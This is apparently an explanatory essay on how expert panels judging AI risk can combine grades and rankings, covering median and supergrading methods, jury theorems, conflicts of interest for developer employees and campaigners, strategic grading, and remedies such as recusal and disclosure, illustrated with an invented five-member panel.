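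I think a simpler explanation accounts for much of it. If five panellists agree about an event's probability but start their top grade at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, their median grade is the top grade exactly when the probability is at least 80%, as if everyone had the middle standard. The median cancels differences in standards just as it cancels errors. Random dividing points are spread evenly over the scale on average, so the middle standards are usually fairly even too. When the whole panel adopts one random set, there are no differing standards to offset any unevenness in it.

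If this is right, different standards do little harm as long as they vary around a sensible middle. The harm would be greater on an AI risk panel where every member was too reluctant to give the top grade, because the median grade would then be too low.

Lyon and Morreau got similar results when they tried larger errors, other panel sizes, and errors that grew with the number of grades. They also tried probabilities from a real forecasting project, with typical errors of about 12 points. In that version, panels with even, shared standards always did at least as well as panels with different ones. When most of the events were very likely, all three kinds of panel did poorly because too many events got the same few grades.

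The study weakens the main argument against grades by showing that a simulated panel can find the riskiest items fairly well even if its members' standards differ greatly. It doesn't compare grades with rankings directly, because none of the simulated panels submits rankings. It also assumes that each panellist's errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, which is optimistic for AI risk.

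### When training makes a panel worse

Panels with arbitrary shared standards did poorly, so discussing a scale during training could make a panel's results worse if one confident member persuades the others to adopt a bad one.

Whether a scale is bad depends on what the panel is grading. *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence* (Morreau and Lyon, 2016) simulates three physicians who use the grades low, medium and high to find the most probable of 30 disorders, with 2,000 runs of each version. When nearly all the disorders were improbable, the best shared standard divided the grades at 25% and 50%. The worst divided them at 50% and 75%, and did worse than giving each physician random standards. When several disorders were fairly likely, these results were reversed, and 50% and 75% did best. The successful standards divided the grades at points that could separate the leading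 disorders from the rest.

General-purpose scales may be too coarse for AI risk. The Delphi panel's estimated chances of catastrophe for its five most severe risks all fall in the range that EFSA's scale calls "unlikely". Even experts who applied the labels perfectly could not use them to show which of the five was most likely to cause a catastrophe. An organiser who expects most answers to fall in that range could divide it into several grades, but should run a small pilot first because that expectation may be wrong.

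### Making use of different standards

Morreau (2019), in *Supergrading*, proposes a method that uses the differences between graders' standards instead of cancelling them out. For example, two people at a fair call each ox heavy or light. One calls an ox heavy if it weighs at least 1,000 kilos, and the other if it weighs at least 500. If both call an ox heavy, it weighs at least 1,000 kilos. If both call it light, it weighs less than 500, and if they disagree, it is somewhere in between. Together they sort the oxen into three classes, although each uses only two words. Adding a third person whose limit is 750 kilos gives four classes.

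A *supergrade* is the list of grades that an item receives from all the graders. One item ranks above another if no grader gives it a lower grade and at least one gives it a higher grade. The organiser can make this comparison without knowing anybody's standards, even if the graders use different scales.

Morreau gives an example in which a group of less able but more varied graders ranks four oxen better than a more able group does. The oxen weigh 375, 625, 875 and 1,125 kilos. Each member of the first group can reliably sort them into only two classes, but the members divide the classes at different weights (500, 750 and 1,000 kilos), so together they get all four oxen in the right order. Each member of the second group can sort them into three classes, but everyone draws the same lines, so the group still has only three classes and can't rank all four oxen.

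The example depends on every grader being correct by their own standards. In the invented panel, E1 grades P above Q while E3 grades Q above P, so they can't both be right, whatever their standards. Supergrading therefore can't order P and Q, and because of E4 it can't order R and S either. It establishes only that P and Q are both riskier than R and S, which the graders already agreed on.

Morreau suggests first taking the median grade within each group of people who share a standard, to reduce errors, and then combining the groups' medians into supergrades. He also describes how doctors could use the idea to grade videos of diseased bowels as normal, mild, moderate or severe. One reader would judge only whether a case is worse than normal, another whether it is worse than mild, and a third whether it is worse than moderate. Each question is easier than choosing among four grades, though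 Morreau says it remains to be seen whether the results would be more accurate.

A panel on AI risk could divide the work in the same way, with some experts judging only whether a model's risk is at least "severe" and others only whether it is "catastrophic". But a panel of five would have just one or two experts on each question, and hardly anyone to correct their mistakes. I would try this only with a much larger panel.

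An ordinary mean already provides some of the benefit. If each grade covers 20 percentage points, an expert will give two models whose risks differ by 10 points the same grade about half the time. If five experts set the boundaries between grades independently, the chance that every one of them gives the two models the same grade is about 3%. So the mean grade will usually distinguish the models, as long as the experts' errors are small compared with 10 points.

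### A jury theorem for grades

The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each juror is independently right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) reports that when each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three jurors and 84.6% with 25. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 15.4% for a jury of 25.

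Morreau (2020), in *Democracy without Enlightenment*, proves a jury theorem for median grades. According to the summary of his 2018 talk at ILLC's *Computational Social Choice Seminar*, the theorem requires errors to be distributed in the right way across the group, but doesn't require individual members to be competent. A large enough group can then be almost certain to judge correctly even if each member is very unlikely to. Dietrich and List's result about the median, in which panellists who are right only 30% of the time form an accurate panel, holds for a similar reason. Grades that are too high can balance grades that are too low, whereas all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question err in the same direction.

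In a talk at Stockholm University, Morreau claimed that this gives panels that grade an advantage over those that vote by majority. A small example shows how that can happen. The correct grades are 4 for model M and 3 for model N, and five new experts grade them as follows:

| | M | N | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 1 | M |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 2 | M |
| Expert 3 | 4 | 5 | N |
| Expert 4 | 2 | 3 | N |
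| Expert 5 | 2 | 3 | N |
| Collective result | Median 4 | Median 3 | N, by three to two |

No expert grades both models correctly, but both median grades are correct. The majority ranks the models in the wrong order. If the correct grades were 3 for M and 4 for N, the same answers would make the majority right and the medians wrong. The example shows only that combining grades can be more accurate than combining rankings. How often it is depends on how the experts' errors are distributed.

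Errors can't balance at the top of the scale, which matters particularly for AI risk. If a model deserves a 5, the top grade, nobody can grade it too high, so the median is 5 only if more than half of the panel gives it a 5. For the most dangerous models, the panellists therefore need to be right more often than not, just as Condorcet's jurors do.

The median also has no advantage over a majority vote when the only question is whether a model reaches a threshold. The median of five grades is 4 or more exactly when at least three of the five experts give a 4 or more.

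### Where rankings do better

People can often compare two things more accurately than they can score either one, as the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* showed. Wang and Shah accept that rankings are often easier and faster to give, and that people who spend little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own comparisons. They think these differences disappear in work such as peer review, where people put considerable time and effort into each judgement. A panel that studies safety tests for days is more like peer review than a quick online task, so it may gain little from comparing instead of scoring.

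Comparing items two at a time also becomes laborious as the list grows. An expert needs at most five comparisons to order four models, hardly more than the four grades needed to score them. Ordering 24 risks may take 80 or more comparisons even with the best possible method, against 24 grades. Each comparison may be easier than a grade, but an expert who is tired after the first fifty will probably make more mistakes.

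The clearest advantage of rankings is that they preserve small differences. Morreau points out that the Michelin guide has only four ratings, from no stars to three, for tens of thousands of restaurants, so it can't come close to ranking them all. Coarse grades do the most damage when the decision concerns a few items near the top. In Lyon and Morreau's simulation, a panel tries to pick the ten most probable of 100 events. If it uses only two grades, split at 50%, about 50 events get the higher grade. The panel then has to pick ten of those at random, and on average finds about two of the ten most probable. Experts who could order those 50 events even roughly would do much better.

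The same problem would arise if a regulator asked a panel to grade 40 AI models but had time to examine only three of them. On a five-grade scale, a dozen models might well tie for the top grade, and the regulator couldn't tell from the grades which three to examine.

### Asking for both

Grades and rankings fail in different ways, so an organiser can often learn more by combining them. The simplest way is to collect grades and then ask each expert to rank the items they gave the same grade. For four models and five grades, this increases the number of possible answers from 625 to 1,680. The grades still show each model's level of risk, and no expert has to report a tie between models they can tell apart. When there are many items, the experts need to rank only the tied ones that the organiser must choose between, such as the dozen models competing for three examinations.

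Asking separately for a full ranking takes longer but provides a check. If an expert ranks Q above P after giving P the higher grade, one of the answers is probably a slip, or the expert has understood the two questions differently. The organiser can ask the expert which it is before combining anything.

Each expert could also rank the models and draw a line below the last one that needs extra safeguards. E1 and E2 would put only P above the line, E3 and E4 only Q, and E5 both. P and Q would then each be above the line for three of the five experts, which agrees with their median grades of 4. This is less work than grading every model, and it answers the question about the threshold as well as the median does. But the line depends on each expert's standard just as a grade does, so the organiser still has to define "needs extra safeguards". The line also doesn't show how far above it a model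 is.

In the invented panel, whether P or Q comes first depends on whether the organiser uses mean grades or rankings. If the regulator can examine only one model, then before choosing a formula the organiser should ask E1 and E2 what evidence they have for their two-step gaps.

The table below matches the methods to common decisions. "A few" means up to about ten items, because ranking longer lists takes a lot of effort and grades start to produce many ties. The limits are rough, and no experiment has tested the whole table on AI risk panels.

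| Decision | Panel | Number of items | What to collect | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models reach a limit? | Shares clear anchors | Any | Grades | Median, or another quantile chosen beforehand |
| Which models reach a limit? | Has standards that nobody can align | Any | Probabilities of a precisely defined harm | Mean or median |
| Which model should a regulator examine first? | Every member knows every model | A few | Rankings | Pairwise majority or Borda count |
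| Which risks are the most serious? | Each member knows only some of them | Many | Rankings of the risks each member knows | Bradley-Terry model, if comparisons connect all the risks |
| Which few of many models need attention? | Every member can grade every model | Many | Grades, then rankings of the models tied at the cut-off | Median for the grades, Borda count for the ties |
| Which models reach a limit, and in what order? | Every member knows every model | A few | Grades and rankings | Median for the limit, pairwise majority for the order |
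| How much harm should we expect? | Can give probabilities | A few | A probability for every grade | Average the probabilities, then weight each level of harm |

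## How employment by a developer can affect a panellist's grades

So far, every method has treated E5's grades like everyone else's, although E5 works for the company that developed P. On the invented panel, E5's grade for P happens to decide the outcome. If E5 lowered it from 4 to 3, P's mean would fall from 4.0 to 3.8 and its median from 4 to 3, so neither rule would require the extra safeguards for P. E5's ranking also decides the order of the models, because E5 is one of only three experts out of five who rank Q above P.

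The *own-employer effect* is the change in a panellist's grade for an item caused by their employer having made it. For E5, it is the difference between the 4 they gave P and the grade they would have given the same model, on the same evidence, if another company had made it. Nobody can observe that second grade, so the effect is hard to measure.

### From the job to the grade

The most obvious influence on an employee's grades is money. Suppose E5 owns $500,000 of the company's shares and expects extra safeguards for P to lower the share price by 4%. A collective grade of 4 would then cost E5 $20,000. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). The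 letter was about the companies, but their shareholders have some of the same incentives.

An employee without shares may still grade leniently to protect their career. Some of the letter's signatories said they feared retaliation for speaking out. Loyalty can also make grades more lenient, even without any threat. Someone who has spent two years building P's safeguards will find it hard to call them inadequate, and may sincerely believe that they work.

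Confidentiality can distort a panel's result even when the employee grades honestly. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Suppose E5 has seen P fail a secret safety test. E5 can give P a 5 but can't explain why. If the panellists read each other's reasons before revising their grades, E5 will persuade hardly anyone, while an outsider who argues well for a 3 may persuade several. OpenAI replied to the letter that its staff could use an anonymous hotline, question-and-answer sessions with the board and other internal channels, and that it had to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosure. These channels may help the company find its own mistakes, but they don't let E5 explain a grade to an outside panel.

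A developer can also influence the result by choosing which employee joins the panel. Suppose ten employees know P well enough to grade it, and five would give it a 5 and five would give it a 3. If the company sends someone who would give it a 3, the panel gets an honest, well-informed grade that is still misleading about what the company's experts think. Questioning the panellist's honesty would not reveal the bias, because it comes from the company's choice of panellist.

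Finally, employment by a developer can affect the grades a panellist gives to competitors. E5 gave Q a 5, the highest grade Q received from the panel. If E5 had given Q a 3 instead, Q's median would have been 3 and Q would not have needed extra safeguards. An employee who wants to make P look better can lower P's grade or raise Q's. An organiser who collects grades can at least see which of the two is out of line with the rest of the panel, but can't tell them apart in a ranking.

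### Other reasons for employees' grades to differ

Employees may give different grades simply because they know more. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that AI companies have a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. If E5 has seen the results of a long series of attack tests on P's filters, E5's grade may be more accurate than the outsiders' grades, whether it is lower because the filters stopped every attack or higher because they failed.

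People also choose where to work partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control has less reason to avoid helping to build it. Someone who thinks it could be catastrophic may refuse to work for a developer, or may join its safety team to make a catastrophe less likely. Employees with either view would probably have given similar grades to the ones they gave, even if they had never taken the job.

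Experts' knowledge is hard to separate from their prior beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. One was scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read that research, and we can't tell from the survey which came first.

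The average gap between employees and outsiders combines all these causes. If employees grade a model half a point lower than outsiders on average, their extra knowledge might lower their grades by 0.2 points and their stake by 0.6, while their prior beliefs raise them by 0.3. If their prior beliefs raised them by 0.8 instead, the two groups would give the same average grade, even though the stake still lowered employees' grades by 0.6.

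### Which way the bias runs

The 2024 letter shows that developers' staff don't always understate risk, so an organiser can't safely add half a point to E5's grade for P just because E5 works for a developer. The letter's signatories warned of dangers as serious as human extinction and asked their employers not to punish staff who go public when internal processes fail. They chose to sign, so they don't represent all employees, but a panel that invites people known for their work on AI risk could easily include someone like them.

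Financial interests can also lead employees to overstate danger. A model that could help design a weapon can probably do other difficult scientific work, so a high grade for dangerous capabilities may impress investors and customers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with the public predictions of company leaders, who expected much faster progress. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. On average, the panel's experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 that matches some of the leaders' claims. Bold predictions help companies raise money, though the leaders may have been sincere and better informed.

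An employee could also grade their own company's model harshly to avoid looking biased, or favour strict safeguards that smaller competitors can't afford.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the question. The same employee might exaggerate both what P can do and how well its filters work. If the panel gives one grade for overall risk, these errors could cancel out or one could outweigh the other. Separate grades for P's capabilities and its safeguards would make both errors easier to notice.

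### What the surveys show

Field's survey asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported the average answers of three groups:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
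| We can always just turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry group was more likely than academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but it was also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Both differences are small. The averages are consistent with groups of about 14 industry professionals and 55 academics, and with so few people, the 0.3-point gap on overstated risks could easily be due to chance.

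Safety researchers stand out much more clearly, though judging by the averages there were only seven. Most came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded Field's work, so their strong concern about AI is hardly surprising.

None of this measures whether people grade their own employer differently. The questions were about AI in general, so nobody had to judge a product their own employer sells. "Industry" includes engineers at any company that uses AI, and a safety researcher may work for a developer. Field's survey also had a response rate of about 10%.

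An older survey does separate out the developers' staff. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. The comparison by sector covered 25 people from such companies (called "labs" in the survey), 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Respondents rated 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

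| Practice | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let independent researchers use released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Let other labs scrutinise a lab's work | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tell other labs before releasing a powerful model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tell the government before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

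Lab staff supported the practices more strongly overall than either of the other groups, which counts against the idea that employees always oppose safety measures. But labs already followed or planned to follow some of the 50 practices, so a loyal employee would have agreed with those too.

The exceptions were two measures that could delay a lab's own products. Lab staff gave less support than the others to telling the government before a release and to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities. Their average for pausing was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Perhaps lab staff were protecting their employer's products, or perhaps they knew more about the practical problems. The differences could also be due to chance, because Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sectors on any single practice.

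The difference in the overall averages was statistically significant, but the test pooled the answers to all 50 statements. Each person gave up to 50 answers, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Schuett and colleagues advise caution because the groups were small. The survey dates from April and May 2023, and opinions inside the labs may have changed since.

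The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel includes 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. In the first three surveys, the Institute compared these groups in pairs on questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the Institute concluded that the groups make similar forecasts.

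But only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If these 20 gave an event a probability 10 points higher, on average, than the other 56 did, the average for the whole industry group would rise by only 2.6 points, which would be easy to miss. The questions were also about matters such as mathematics, investment and electricity use, in which an employee has a different stake than in a safety grade.

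The same panel has since answered questions about risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate predictions, put it at 70%. The post combines all the experts into one group, so readers can't see whether company staff answered differently. Comparing the 20 employees with the other experts would be more relevant to AI risk panels than anything in the earlier surveys, though it wouldn't show how people grade their own employer's models.

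Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 27 AI industry professionals but combined them with 25 policy specialists in most of their analysis. If AI progress is rapid, the combined group expected the economy to grow 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. But the study found much more disagreement within each group than between groups. In the combined group, the middle half of the estimates for the chance of slow AI progress ran from 16.5% to 60%. Because individual opinions vary this much, a one-step difference between E5's grade and a colleague's is almost no evidence that E5's employer affected the grade.

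### When developers ask their own staff

A conflict of interest is clearest when a developer asks its own employees to judge its model. Employees are worth asking because they may have used the model for weeks, including versions without filters, and seen failures that the company never published. But they all have a similar stake, and the company chooses whom to ask, what to ask and how many worried answers would lead it to act.

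Suppose P's developer asks 20 employees whether P could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and will add safeguards if at least ten say yes. Ten think it could, but two of them misread the question and answer no. Two of the other ten misread it and answer yes, so the count is still ten. Managers then speak to everyone who said yes, to make sure they understood the question. The two who said yes by mistake change their answers, and the count falls to eight. Both corrections are right, but nobody checks the no answers, so the developer doesn't add the safeguards that an accurate count would have required.

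The developer can influence the answers just as much through the wording of the question. Employees who would say that P could help an amateur "substantially" may not say that it could guide one "through every step". A reader needs to know the exact question, how the company chose the respondents, how many declined to answer, and whether anyone changed an answer after a follow-up.

If employees tend to understate risk, a warning from them deserves more weight than a reassurance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. An unbiased employee would call a dangerous model dangerous 80% of the time and a safe model dangerous 20% of the time. A biased employee reaches the same conclusions but, half the time they conclude a model is dangerous, calls it safe.

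| Employee's answer | Chance that the model is dangerous, if the employee is unbiased | Chance that the model is dangerous, if the employee is biased |
|---|---|---|
| "It's dangerous" | 80% | 80% |
| "It's safe" | 20% | 40% |

A warning from the biased employee is as informative as one from the unbiased employee, because the bias never produces false alarms. The biased employee's reassurance is much less informative, because this employee often calls dangerous models safe. If the bias led the employee to exaggerate danger, perhaps to make the model look impressive, the warning would be less informative instead.

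### The Delphi study's defence

Saeri and colleagues say in their statement on competing interests that they collected the experts' answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. They argue that this limits how much individual interests could influence the results. They add that no author with a competing interest helped to design the study or analyse the data.

Anonymity helps protect E5's career, because P's developer can't punish E5 for giving P a 5 if it can't find out how E5 graded P. But anonymity doesn't affect the value of E5's shares or E5's loyalty to colleagues, and it removes the embarrassment of visibly favouring an employer. It also hides E5's stake from the other panellists. A comment that plays down a risk may deserve a closer look if its writer sells the product, but the Delphi experts saw the comments without names, so they couldn't tell whether the writer did.

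Aggregation protects well against one person with an unusual interest. If one of the 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities had lowered their estimated chance of catastrophe from 50% to zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. For environmental harm, which 34 experts rated, the same change would have lowered the average by 1.5 points. E5 supplies a fifth of the grades on the invented panel.

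A larger panel doesn't dilute a shared interest, however, if the same proportion of panellists have it. If a quarter of the panellists each lower their estimates by 8 points, the average falls by 2 points whether the panel has 20 members or 2,000. That would be enough to move inequality and unemployment, which the Delphi panel put at 11% with pragmatic mitigations, below the study's 10% line. Recruitment can make shared interests more common. Saeri and colleagues let participants nominate colleagues, which is a sensible way to find specialists but can also bring in several people from one employer.

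The defence is stronger for the Delphi study than it would be for a panel on individual models, because the experts rated 24 broad kinds of risk and no single answer led to extra safeguards on a named product. Their ratings of responsibility come closer to a direct conflict of interest. An employee of a general-purpose AI developer might prefer governments to take more responsibility, and a government adviser might prefer developers to take more.

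The published affiliations don't show how common such interests were. Nearly 40 of the 188 authors, many of whom also served on the panel, are listed as "Independent", which doesn't tell readers where their income comes from. Others work for companies that may gain if people take AI risk more seriously, such as Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say that it did not influence the collection or analysis of the data. Two of the bank's staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They could hardly have changed the results of a 272-person panel, but readers should know that they took part.

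### Campaigners on the panel

People can have a stake in a grade without earning money from it. The Future of Life Institute lists seven reviewers for its July 2026 AI Safety Index, none with a job at an assessed company. But they include Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, who initiated a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

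A campaigner who gave the companies good grades could disappoint supporters and weaken the case for new laws. People also find it hard to back down from a public position. Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the same page as the results. That doesn't show that he graded unfairly, because he may have reached this view by studying the evidence. Campaigners, like employees, often choose their work because of what they already believe.

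Other reviewers have less obvious ties. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, signed the 2024 letter calling for better protection for staff who raise concerns, and the Index assesses companies' whistleblowing policies. Yi Zeng leads an AI safety institute in Beijing and helped grade three Chinese companies along with their American and European competitors. Excluding everyone with a public position or a national tie would leave very few people who know the subject.

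Unlike an employee's stake, a campaigner's tends to affect the companies' scores rather than their order. If Revanur and Krueger had each graded every company one full letter too harshly in every domain, the average of the seven reviewers' grades would be about 0.29 points too low. Without this bias, Anthropic's score would be 2.95 instead of 2.66, and its overall grade would be a B- instead of a C+. The other leading companies' scores would rise by the same amount, so their order wouldn't change.

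A developer's employee who favours one company can change the companies' ranking as well as their scores. For a regulator who only wants to know which company to inspect first, this bias is a bigger problem than that of a campaigner who is equally harsh on every company. If the regulator has to decide whether a company meets a fixed standard, either bias could lead to the wrong decision.

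## Limiting a conflict's effect on the result

Suppose E5 gives P a 1 instead of an honest 4 to spare their employer the extra safeguards. P's mean falls from 4.0 to 3.4 and its median from 4 to 3, so neither rule would require the safeguards for P. If the organiser collects rankings instead and E5 puts P last, P's Borda points fall from 12 to 10, but the order of the models stays Q, P, R, S.

*Strategic grading* means reporting a grade the grader doesn't believe is right, to change the collective result. It didn't change the ranking here, mainly because Q was already first and R and S were too far behind to catch P. A ranking also can't put a model over a threshold, so E5 had less to gain from lying.

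Lowering the grade by one step, to 3, would also have been enough to avoid the safeguards. E3 and E4 honestly gave P a 3, so nobody would have found a 3 from E5 odd.

### When a median resists strategic grading

If the organiser uses the mean, anyone who disagrees with the result can pull it towards their own view by exaggerating. E3's honest grade for P is 3, which is below the mean of 4.0. By reporting a 1, E3 could lower the mean to 3.6, closer to E3's real opinion. The median would stay at 4, because E3's honest grade is already below it. Dietrich and List prove that the median and the other quantile rules never let panellists do this on a single question.

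Their proof covers people who want the collective grade to be close to their own honest grade. E5's honest grade for P is 4, which is already the median, so E5 would have no reason to lie with that aim. But the proof doesn't cover an E5 who is protecting an employer and wants a low grade whatever P deserves.

E5 could change the median only because E5's grade was the middle one, with two 3s below it and two 5s above. If E3 had given P a 4 instead of a 3, the median would have stayed at 4 even with E5's 1. The median also limits E5's effect, because it can't fall below 3 however low E5 grades P, while the mean falls by 0.2 for each point E5 takes off.

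The protection can fail when questions are linked. In the earlier example of three experts estimating deaths from an attack, Expert C's own answers implied 1 expected death, but the panel's medians (a 20% chance of 50 deaths) implied 10. If C falsely puts the number of deaths in an attack at 10 instead of 50, the median number falls to 10 and the expected deaths to 2, much closer to C's real estimate of 1.

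Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule can prevent such lies if it also accepts all consistent answers, gives consistent results, treats panellists alike and favours neither side of a split panel. The organiser can still protect the most important figure by taking the median of the experts' own estimates of expected deaths. That median is 4, and C, whose estimate is already below it, can't lower it by reporting a smaller number.

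Dietrich and List add that people who could manipulate the result may not do so, depending on what they know about the others' answers and how much they care about being truthful. After one round of a Delphi study, E5 would know that the outsiders are split between 3s and 5s and that E5's own grade decides the median. The organiser could share only the reasons between rounds, not the grades, but honest panellists would then find it harder to see where they disagree.

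### False rankings

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that switching to rankings doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any rule that uses people's rankings to choose a single winner from three or more possible winners. Unless one person always decides the winner, someone can sometimes get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking.

On the invented panel, E1, who has no tie to any developer, has such an opportunity under the Borda count. E1 thinks P is the riskiest model and wants the regulator to examine it first, but Q leads P by 13 points to 12. If E1 moves Q from second place to last, without believing that Q is safer than R and S, Q drops to 11 points and P wins.

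This trick fails under pairwise majority, because three of the five experts still rank Q above P. The theorem implies that other sets of rankings would let an expert manipulate pairwise majority too, for example when the majorities form a cycle and the organiser needs a further rule to pick a winner. An organiser should still prefer pairwise majority if the experts know each other's views and care strongly about which model comes first.

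In the theorem, a person's true ranking is the order in which they want the options to win. E5's preferred order may be unrelated to which models E5 thinks are dangerous. So even a rule that rewarded everybody for stating their wishes truthfully wouldn't give the organiser E5's honest view of the risks.

### Removing, trimming and down-weighting

The organiser can remove E5 from the panel, or keep E5 but ask for *recusal*, in which a panellist withdraws from judging any item they have a stake in. Two milder remedies let E5 grade every model but limit the effect of those grades. With trimming, the organiser drops the highest and lowest grade for each model and averages the other three. With down-weighting, E5's grades count less than the others', here half as much.

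| Rule | P if E5 gives it an honest 4 | P if E5 gives it a 1 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Median of all five | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Mean, with half weight for E5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Mean, with E5 recused from P | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean, with E5 removed | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Only removal and recusal make P's result independent of what E5 reports. Trimming drops E5's 1 but also one of the outsiders' 5s, and the remaining 3, 3 and 5 average less than the threshold of 4. Down-weighting fails because the outsiders' mean is exactly 4, so giving E5's 1 any weight pulls P below the threshold.

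Trimming is also a poor remedy because it can discard a grade based on information the other graders lack. Suppose four outsiders give a model a 2, but an employee who has seen it fail a secret test gives it a 5. The ordinary mean is 2.6, but the trimmed mean is 2.0 because trimming removes the employee's grade, the only one that reflects the test.

Removing E5 has side effects. P and Q now tie at 10 Borda points, and two experts rank P above Q while two rank Q above P, so the rankings no longer show which is riskier. The panel also now has an even number of members, so each model has two middle grades, 3 and 5 for P and 3 and 4 for Q. Neither model needs safeguards if the organiser takes the lower middle grade as the median, but both do if the organiser takes the higher one.

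A fifth outsider would make the number of graders odd again. But the other four are evenly split between 3s and 5s, so P's median would be whatever grade the fifth gave, as long as it was at least a 3. When a panel is this evenly divided, the organiser is choosing whether the person who decides the median should work for the developer.

If E5 withdraws only from grading P, E5's grade of 5 for Q still counts. If P's developer competes with Q's, E5 has a stake in Q too and should withdraw from grading both. Q's mean is then 3.5, the same as if E5 had left the panel. The largest AI developers nearly all compete with each other, so a recusal rule that covers competitors effectively removes their employees from most panels on frontier models.

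Partial recusal also distorts the Borda count. If E5 ranks only Q, R and S, then E5 gives Q 2 points for beating R and S. Q leads P by 12 to 10 as a result, even though the four experts who compared P with Q are evenly split. An organiser who allows partial recusal should therefore compare the models pair by pair.

### How much bias is worth tolerating

If E5 is removed, the panel loses E5's knowledge. Suppose the four outsiders' grades are each typically off by 1 point and their errors are independent, so their mean is typically off by 0.5. Suppose also that E5 has seen secret tests and is typically off by only 0.5. If E5 is unbiased, including E5's grade in the mean reduces the panel's typical error to about 0.41.

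If E5 also shades the grade downwards by less than about 1.4 points, the panel is still more accurate with E5 than without, measured by average squared error. If E5 knows no more than the outsiders do, the limit is about 1.1 points. A cut from 4 to 1 far exceeds both limits, but the milder leniency of an employee who sincerely trusts the company's filters might not.

These figures depend on made-up errors, and an organiser won't know the real ones. But they show that a conflict of interest alone doesn't justify discarding a well-informed grade when the aim is an accurate estimate. The case for discarding it is stronger when the aim is to decide on safeguards, because an employee's leniency on the employer's model always pushes towards safeguards that are too weak.

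### Disclosure, and witnesses without a vote

With disclosure, E5's grade stays in the result and readers learn about E5's job. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations of AI systems, includes a template for such disclosures. Its integrity section has fields for how the organiser selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest, and their pay and incentives. The fields on selection and pay matter for E5, since the developer may have chosen which employee to send and may pay that employee partly in shares.

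Disclosing a conflict keeps the panellist's expertise but leaves the scores unchanged. A reader who learns that E5, one of the five panellists, works for P's developer still can't tell whether P's 3.4 should be 3.5 or 4.0. Disclosure is much more useful when the organiser also reports the result without E5's grades.

An organiser can instead hear E5 as a witness, who presents evidence and answers questions while the other four do the grading. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do something similar when they write treatment guidelines together. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a panellist with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The rule also covers ties to makers of competing products, so a similar rule would stop E5 from voting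 on Q.

For most panels, the best remedy seems to be letting the conflicted expert share information without grading, because the other experts can still use what that expert knows. If E5 reveals that P failed a safety test, E3 and E4 might raise their grades from 3 to 4, which would raise P's mean to 4.5.

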